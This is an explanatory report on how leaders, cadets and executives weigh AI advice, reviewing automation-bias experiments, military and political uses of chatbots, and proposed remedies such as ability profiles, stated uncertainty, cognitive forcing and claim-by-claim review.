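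In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately". DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reports that the Eighth Army used AI to predict its supply needs. Taylor also said he was trying to build models to help with personal decisions that affect his organisation and its readiness. Blaze Media's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI* reports that the Army later said he uses no AI tools for personnel, operational or command decisions and had only been exploring them. The two accounts could both be true, since a general can ask a chatbot how to think about a decision without letting it decide.

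Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT and a French chatbot "quite often", according to Mothership's *Swedish prime minister roasted for using ChatGPT 'quite often' for 2nd opinion* (2025). iAfrica quotes the questions he had in mind: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He seems to be testing ideas more than deferring to a machine, but nobody has published the conversations or compared them with what his government did.

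During the US strikes on Iran in early 2026, Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that Claude worked inside Palantir's Maven system and helped produce about 1,000 ranked targets on the first day. Maven can also recommend a weapon for each target and assess the legal grounds for a strike.

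These cases leave different amounts of judgement to the person:

| What the AI produces | Documented case | What the person still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A draft or summary | Reports to Congress | Whether the text is accurate and complete |
| A forecast | Supply needs in South Korea | How likely the forecast is to be right |
| A second opinion | Kristersson's questions | Whether to reconsider |
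| A ranked list of actions | Targets in Iran | Which actions to take, and whether better ones are missing |

A model used for drafting can end up giving advice without anyone noticing. When an official asks a model to cut a 60-page report to two pages for a minister, the model's summary determines which facts the minister will see.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

Reports of AI use rarely show whether the advice was right or what the person would have done without it, but an experiment can control both. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy.

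1. Each person learned to recognise the aircraft and practised on five of them, with no time limit and immediate feedback.
2. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden.
3. After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer. The researchers described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training. Whatever the description, they decided at random whether the recommendation would be right.
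4. The person could keep the first answer or change it.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's background in AI. They estimated how often people changed their answers after advice from the AI as this background increased:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
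| Experience (programming and using AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These rates understate how much weight people gave the AI, because only advice that disagrees with an answer gives someone a reason to change it. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it disagreed with people's answers about half the time. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the AI had just confirmed, people followed contrary advice about 40% of the time at the lowest level of background, 50% at the peak and 32% at the highest level.

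Horowitz and Kahn conclude that automation bias is worst among people who know just enough about AI to overestimate it. This is plausible, but a person who changes an answer more often doesn't necessarily trust the AI too much. On average, participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

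Another of their results is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People with more background therefore seem to have been better at choosing when to follow the AI. The estimates for the highest level of background are uncertain, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

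If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a quick expansion like GenAI.mil's could temporarily increase overtrust by giving many people their first, limited experience of AI. Research by the consulting firm BCG is consistent with this. McGlauflin (2023) reports that people given half an hour's training on ChatGPT, including its limitations, did worse on a business problem than people without the training, because they became overconfident.

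### Cadets at West Point

Soldiers might respond to advice differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The figures for AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

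| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change their answer after right AI advice, as a share of all AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, even after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice results, and background and trust in AI. The real difference may be larger, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably got more first answers right.

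The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in training. For the public, the description made almost no difference. The cadets' response was sensible, because they had no way to know that the "tested" adviser was no more accurate.

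Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they can't prove it. Their results give little support to AI training as the cause, because a person's background in AI made no significant difference once they accounted for whether the person was a cadet or a member of the public. The groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, though the five practice rounds measured this only roughly.

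I don't think the last row of the table supports Kahn and colleagues' interpretation that cadets reject right advice as often as anyone else. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the test involved AI advice, so the cadets should have received AI advice about 524 times in those rounds. Kahn and colleagues counted 516 cases, so they must have included nearly all the AI advice, even when it matched the cadet's own answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as rejecting right advice.

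Trusting a system too little can still be deadly in a military setting. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Executives' forecasts of a share price

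The cadets were about 22 years old and years away from making strategic decisions. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested about 300 managers and executives, who already make high-stakes decisions. Each participant looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast.

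Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the second forecasts had proved less accurate than the first in the ChatGPT group and more accurate in the discussion groups.

The researchers assigned people at random, so the study is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT made executives more optimistic than talking to peers did. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than the number of participants suggests, because they all forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month. If the price had jumped that month, the more optimistic group would have been more accurate. The study also used an older version of ChatGPT without live market data, which a current model could look up.

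The ChatGPT group also gave more forecasts with decimals. The researchers took this as a sign of overconfidence, but some executives may have copied a precise figure from the chatbot.

The main problem may have been ChatGPT's advice rather than the executives' trust in it. In Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), the finance professor Clifton Green describes research in which language models ranked shares by expected return. The models relied too heavily on past returns, even though their answers showed knowledge of the research on this bias. Changing the prompt reduced the bias only modestly.

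A model's knowledge can mislead people about its reasoning. For example, an executive who gets a clear explanation from a model of why investors mistakenly expect trends to continue could easily assume that the model's own forecast avoids this mistake.

### Crisis simulations with professionals

In experiments closer to strategy, Christopher Whyte put military and policy professionals through two large simulated crises. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where he works, some participants had no AI, some had AI as a support tool, and some had an AI with authority to make decisions.

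When the AI was in charge of several parts of the response, the professionals hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in crises without AI. Whyte doubts that familiarity alone would remove the hesitation, because new technology also makes people unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible.

All of this concerns AI on the participants' own side. Officials facing an opponent's AI might hesitate because they fear what it can do, and that hesitation would be weak evidence about whether they trust their own.

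The experiments suggest that professionals are uneasy about giving an AI authority, but don't settle how professionals treat its advice. Those who behaved as usual with an AI aide may have weighed its suggestions carefully, or they may have regarded the aide as routine and followed it without much thought. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give some participants bad advice and count how often they followed it.

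### Whether leaders would hand over a decision

Some people argue that political leaders and commanders will never let a model make their most important decisions. The Army took this position after Taylor's remarks, when it called operational and personnel decisions "the sole responsibility of commanders and their staff". Leaders have strong reasons to keep control, because they have usually spent years seeking power and voters or superiors will blame them if a decision goes badly. Some of their work is also hard to give to a machine. Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* (2026) points out that the military is full of personality conflicts and bureaucratic turf wars.

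Others reply that advice shapes the options before anyone makes the final choice. Suppose a leader always recognises the best response on a list. If a model cuts ten possible responses to three and leaves out the best one 20% of the time, the leader will miss it 20% of the time, even without deferring to anyone. Shi and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, when people corrected far fewer of a model's errors after it suggested possible answers.

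Human aides also leave things out, but aides who use the same chatbot may all leave out the same thing. If five departments work independently and each overlooks the best response 20% of the time, all five will overlook it only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If they all copy their list from one model that overlooks it 20% of the time, all five will overlook it 20% of the time. But a model's breadth could also improve a list. Its training data covers far more crises than any staff has read about, so it may suggest a response that nobody in the room had considered.

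Time pressure makes a shortlist more influential. In October 1962, Kennedy's first meetings on Cuba were mostly about air strikes, and support for a blockade grew over several days of argument. A shortlist from the first morning might not have included a blockade. The Decoder reports that AI can shorten the planning of complex strikes from days or weeks to minutes or seconds, which researchers call "decision compression".

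US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. If one officer had approved them all that day, he or she would have had about 86 seconds for each target. Ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each. Officers may have approved many of the targets before the war began, so these figures aren't estimates of how long they took. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, already considers a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI-written recommendation, and argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify what standard the commander must meet.

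The Iran war also shows that a leader with formal control over a tool can be unable to stop its use quickly. Hours before the attack, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, as Angelo (2026) also notes in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*. His forces still used Claude to plan the war. According to Olson, the military had built it so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months.

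Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different stages of a decision. I find the claim about final authority convincing for now, at least for choices as visible as going to war. None of these reports suggests that a model advised Trump to attack Iran. But final authority does little to protect a leader from a poor set of options, particularly if the leader doesn't know that a model chose them.

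### From aircraft and share prices to strategy

The experiments with numerical results used tasks that lack most of what makes a decision strategic:

| | Identifying aircraft | Forecasting Nvidia's price | Strategic decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the right answer is known | At once | After a month | Often never |
| Fields involved | One | A few | Several |
| Do others respond to the choice? | No | No | Yes |
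| Cost of an error to those taking part | None | Probably none | High and hard to reverse |
| Apparent breadth of the AI | Narrow | Broad | Broad |

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior personnel do it, not White House officials. Their results are therefore most relevant to someone who checks a system like Maven, though real target selection uses much more than a picture. The results also can't show whether breadth of knowledge leads to deference, because the researchers presented the algorithm as a specialist in identifying aircraft.

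The share-price experiment is more relevant to strategy because the participants were executives, they used a general chatbot, and nobody could look up the answer. Many strategic decisions also involve forecasts. For example, a company that wants to buy a rival needs to estimate what the rival will be worth. But executives normally discuss such a purchase with colleagues, lawyers and a board, and the ChatGPT group wasn't allowed to talk to anyone.

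It is hard to say whether people would defer more or less on a real strategic decision. They couldn't check the advice against a picture, which should make bad advice harder to reject. But they would have more time, more advisers and much more to lose. The cadets' results are a reason not to assume that officers behave like the public, but a cadet's skill at spotting bad advice about aircraft is weak evidence of how well a general would judge advice about a blockade.

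An experiment on shortlists would test the disputed step more directly. Experienced officials in a crisis exercise would receive a briefing paper with three possible responses. In half of the papers, the researchers would leave out the response that a panel of former officials had judged best. The researchers would also tell half of the participants that human staff had written the paper and the other half, who would receive identical papers, that a model had. They could count how often officials proposed the missing response themselves. If officials did so less often when they believed a model had written the list, they would be deferring to the model before making any decision. If they rarely proposed it under either label, the danger would come from shortlists in general, and a model would add to it mainly by writing so many of them.

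## Ways to bring perceived ability closer to actual ability

People who use AI advice follow some that is incorrect and reject some that is correct. Almost anything that makes them more suspicious will make the first mistake less common and the second more common. A remedy is useful if it helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, or if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the ones it adds.

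### Why general distrust doesn't help

Telling people to trust models less is the simplest response to overtrust, but it can make them less accurate. Suppose a model is right on 90 of a user's 100 questions, and the user alone would be right on 60. If a warning makes the user ignore a random half of the model's answers, they get about 45 right from the half they follow and 30 from the half they ignore, for a total of 75 instead of 90. Rejecting answers at random helps only a user who is more accurate than the model.

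Rejecting some of the model's answers can help if the user can tell which ones are likely to be wrong. Suppose the user picked out ten answers of which the model had only four right, and could still get six of those questions right without its help. Their total would rise from 90 correct answers to 92. The gain is small because the model is already right so often.

One good argument for general caution is that some mistakes are much worse than doing nothing. A company that can postpone a takeover should want strong evidence before going ahead. This is a reason to demand more evidence from any adviser, including a human one.

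### Predicting where a model will fail

Users could choose better if they knew what a model was good at. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced a method for this called ADeLe, which rates questions and models on the same scales:

1. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.
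2. Fifteen models answered the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers found the level at which a model succeeds half the time, using only questions that made no higher demand on any other scale. They call this level the model's ability.
4. A small statistical program learned from the ratings and results to predict whether a given model would answer a new question correctly.

For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model whose ability at understanding other minds is 2 will probably fail it, however good the model is at arithmetic.

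The profiles separate knowledge from reasoning. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, including small ones, did better on logic and quantities. A small model with this training can therefore know less than a large model without it and still reason better. An observer who judged both by their general knowledge would wrongly conclude that the large model reasons better.

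Zhou and colleagues scored the program's predictions by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong. Steyvers and colleagues used the same measure for people's judgements. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| o1 | 85% | 81% | 71% |
| Average of all 15 (weighted by accuracy) | 84% | 81% | 75% |

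People who read the models' answers in the Steyvers experiments scored about 59%, and ADeLe's program did better without seeing any answers. The comparison favors the program, because its questions ranged from very easy to very hard, while Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose many that the models were unsure about. Still, it suggests that a user can learn more from what a question demands than from how convincing the answer sounds.

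According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the paper's 2026 publication in *Nature*, the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to come from the table's first column, which covers new questions from familiar tasks and doesn't show the share of predictions that were correct.

The fall in o1's figure to 71% on new benchmarks matters more for strategic decisions, because they rarely resemble a question in any test set. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to gaps in their data, including a shortage of questions too hard for the best models. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version, which covers only text.

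A user with a lot at stake should also read the ability scores cautiously. An ability of 4 means a 50% chance of success at level 4, which is too low for a decision like a merger. An ability profile also leaves out how a model tends to behave. Two models that are equally good at strategy could differ greatly in how readily they recommend a strike. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which builds on ADeLe, argues for measuring these propensities too.

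### Scoring ten abilities separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of mental tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
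| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored 8 points for general knowledge and none for solving new problems on the spot. The zero understates its reasoning, since it could sometimes add in base 9, but anyone who judged GPT-4's reasoning by its knowledge would still have greatly overestimated it. Two years later, GPT-5 scored one point higher for knowledge and seven points higher for reasoning, so the same inference would have been much more accurate.

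The knowledge score covers only what well-educated people usually know, so knowing a thousand times more than that doesn't raise a model's total score. This limit suits a definition of human-level intelligence, but it makes the profile less useful to someone who wants a model for its breadth of knowledge.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread a long record of earlier conversations. This can look like memory to a user until the task runs for weeks and the record becomes too long to handle.

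Critics mostly object to combining the scores into a total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that when scores are added, excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however fast it is. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. Other formulas have their own problems. Multiplying the scores, for instance, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero and hide all the progress between them.

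There are other objections to the profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition requires coverage of many abilities but not success under new conditions. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* complains about a model that made a requested change and, when asked afterwards, said the change was a bad idea. None of the ten scores directly measures whether a model will object to a bad request before carrying it out.

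The profile is also out of date. The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the scores from the original paper. In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed its own list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and opened a public contest to build tests for them. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, objects that neither list has general scales, so neither can predict success on new tasks very well.

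### Two models with the same average

A simplified example shows what a profile adds. Two models have these abilities on an ADeLe-style scale:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose a model meets a demand 50% of the time when the demand equals its ability, 88% when the demand is one level below its ability, 98% when it is two levels below, and 12% when it is one level above. To succeed at a task with two demands, the model must meet both, and its chance of meeting one doesn't depend on whether it meets the other.

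| Decision | Knowledge needed | Reasoning needed | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of 40 countries' safety rules affect a new product? | 4 | 1 | 86% | 12% |
| In what order should a firm close three plants, given all the contracts? | 1 | 4 | 12% | 86% |
| How should a family firm with property in several countries reorganise? | 4 | 4 | 11% | 11% |

Model A suits the first decision and Model B the second. Neither suits the third, although the average of 4 seems to match its demands exactly. Using A for the facts and B for the reasoning would succeed about 77% of the time, if nothing went wrong when the user passed A's facts to B.

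A user who spent an afternoon asking both models factual questions would prefer A, and might then use it to plan the plant closures.

### Phrases of doubt

A profile describes a model's ability in general, but a model can also warn the user about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more answers right. An exploratory analysis suggested that their accuracy improved because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

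Small changes in wording can have a very large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | People who relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

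The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between doubt and certainty is far too large for that.

Rejecting nearly all of a model's doubtful answers does harm if those answers are often right. Suppose a model opens 100 answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and people follow 4% of them. On their own, they would get 40 of the questions right. If the model is right on 60, they get about 41 right, which is 19 fewer than if they had followed every answer. If the model is right on only 20, they get about 39 right, which is 19 more than if they had followed every answer.

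Users need to know whether the model is more likely to be right than they are, and they can't work that out from "I'm not sure". A number would help more. Microsoft's guidance for designers includes "I am 60% confident that" among its examples, and warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, so designers should test them with their actual users. The number must also reflect how likely the model is to be right, because a percentage doesn't help if the model is equally confident in everything.

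A company whose model admits uncertainty may also lose customers to one whose model guesses, if people trust a model less when it expresses doubt.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach changes when people see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

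Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table combines these three forcing designs:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
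| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success on the questions the AI got wrong, though they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The bottom row also illustrates why general distrust fails, since people with no AI did about half as well on the whole task as people with AI.

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but hardly changed the overall results, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, forcing is worthwhile only if each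 mistake it prevents would do at least 2.4 times as much harm as each mistake it adds. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but it suggests reserving forcing for decisions where following bad advice would be very harmful.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting. It also doesn't show how professionals would behave with a modern chatbot. The later ChatBench data weakly suggest that committing to an answer may have a drawback, because people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have already given.

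Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most against wrong advice. The dislike seems fairly mild, though. People found the forcing designs more complex, but when asked whether they would use the system often, they gave those designs an average of 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for plain explanations, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A company might still remove a 30-second delay if a competitor's product had none.

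People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success on the whole task from 2% to 11%. Other people's success rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the main result.

### Checking a decision claim by claim

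None of these methods lets a user check advice that draws on fields they don't know. Specialists can each check the part in their own field, but the advice as a whole can be wrong even if every part is right.

Suppose a manufacturer asks a model whether to buy a foreign rival. The model recommends the purchase and makes four claims:

- The competition authority will approve the deal in 12 months.
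- The rival's factory can switch to the buyer's product in nine months.
- The rival's largest customer is under contract for another 18 months.
- That customer will renew if the new product is available before the contract ends.

A competition lawyer, an engineer, a contract lawyer and a sales director each correctly confirm one claim, but nobody is responsible for adding two of their numbers together. The buyer can't change the factory until the authority approves the deal, so the new product will take 12 + 9 = 21 months, and the contract will have ended three months before that.

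A procedure for such decisions therefore needs a separate test of the step that joins the claims:

1. Before anyone consults the model, the staff write down the options they can think of and the one they prefer. This gives them something to compare with the model's list.
2. The model gives its recommendation and every claim that the recommendation depends on. A member of staff adds any assumptions it left out, such as that the buyer can borrow the money.
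3. The staff turn each claim into an open question. "How long will approval take?" is better than "Will approval take 12 months?", because it doesn't suggest the model's answer.
4. A specialist in the relevant field answers each question before seeing the model's claim, and states how sure they are and what the answer depends on. The engineer might say that the nine months can start only once the buyer owns the factory.
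5. Where a specialist and the model disagree, the staff compare their reasons and look for a document or a second specialist to settle the matter. The model may be the one that is right.
6. Someone who took no part in the earlier steps receives the corrected claims, assumes that they are all true, and looks for ways the recommendation could still fail. This person draws up a timeline and a budget, and checks whether any two claims conflict.
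7. The staff change one important claim at a time and ask the model again in a new conversation. If it still recommends the purchase when approval takes three years, either that claim wasn't supporting the recommendation or the model isn't following its own argument.

The proposed procedure combines the methods above with ordinary professional review and would need its own trial. The arithmetic shows why checking facts alone isn't enough. If each of four independent claims has a 90% chance of being right, all four are right only 66% of the time. If specialists find and correct four fifths of the errors, the chance that all four are right rises to 92%.

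But if the reasoning that joins the claims is sound only 80% of the time, the chance that the whole argument holds is 74%, and even perfect specialists could raise it only to 80%. Any further improvement has to come from steps 6 and 7. The model can help with these steps because it may be the only source with some knowledge of all four fields. Someone should ask it to look for conflicts between the claims, then check any it lists.

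The main cost is the specialists' time. If the checks cost $20,000 and a bad purchase would lose $10 million, they break even if they lower the chance of a bad purchase by 0.2 percentage points. They would not be worth the money for a small decision such as choosing a hotel. In a crisis there may be time for only one or two checks, and it is best to start with the claim that is both most doubtful and most likely to reverse the recommendation if it is false.
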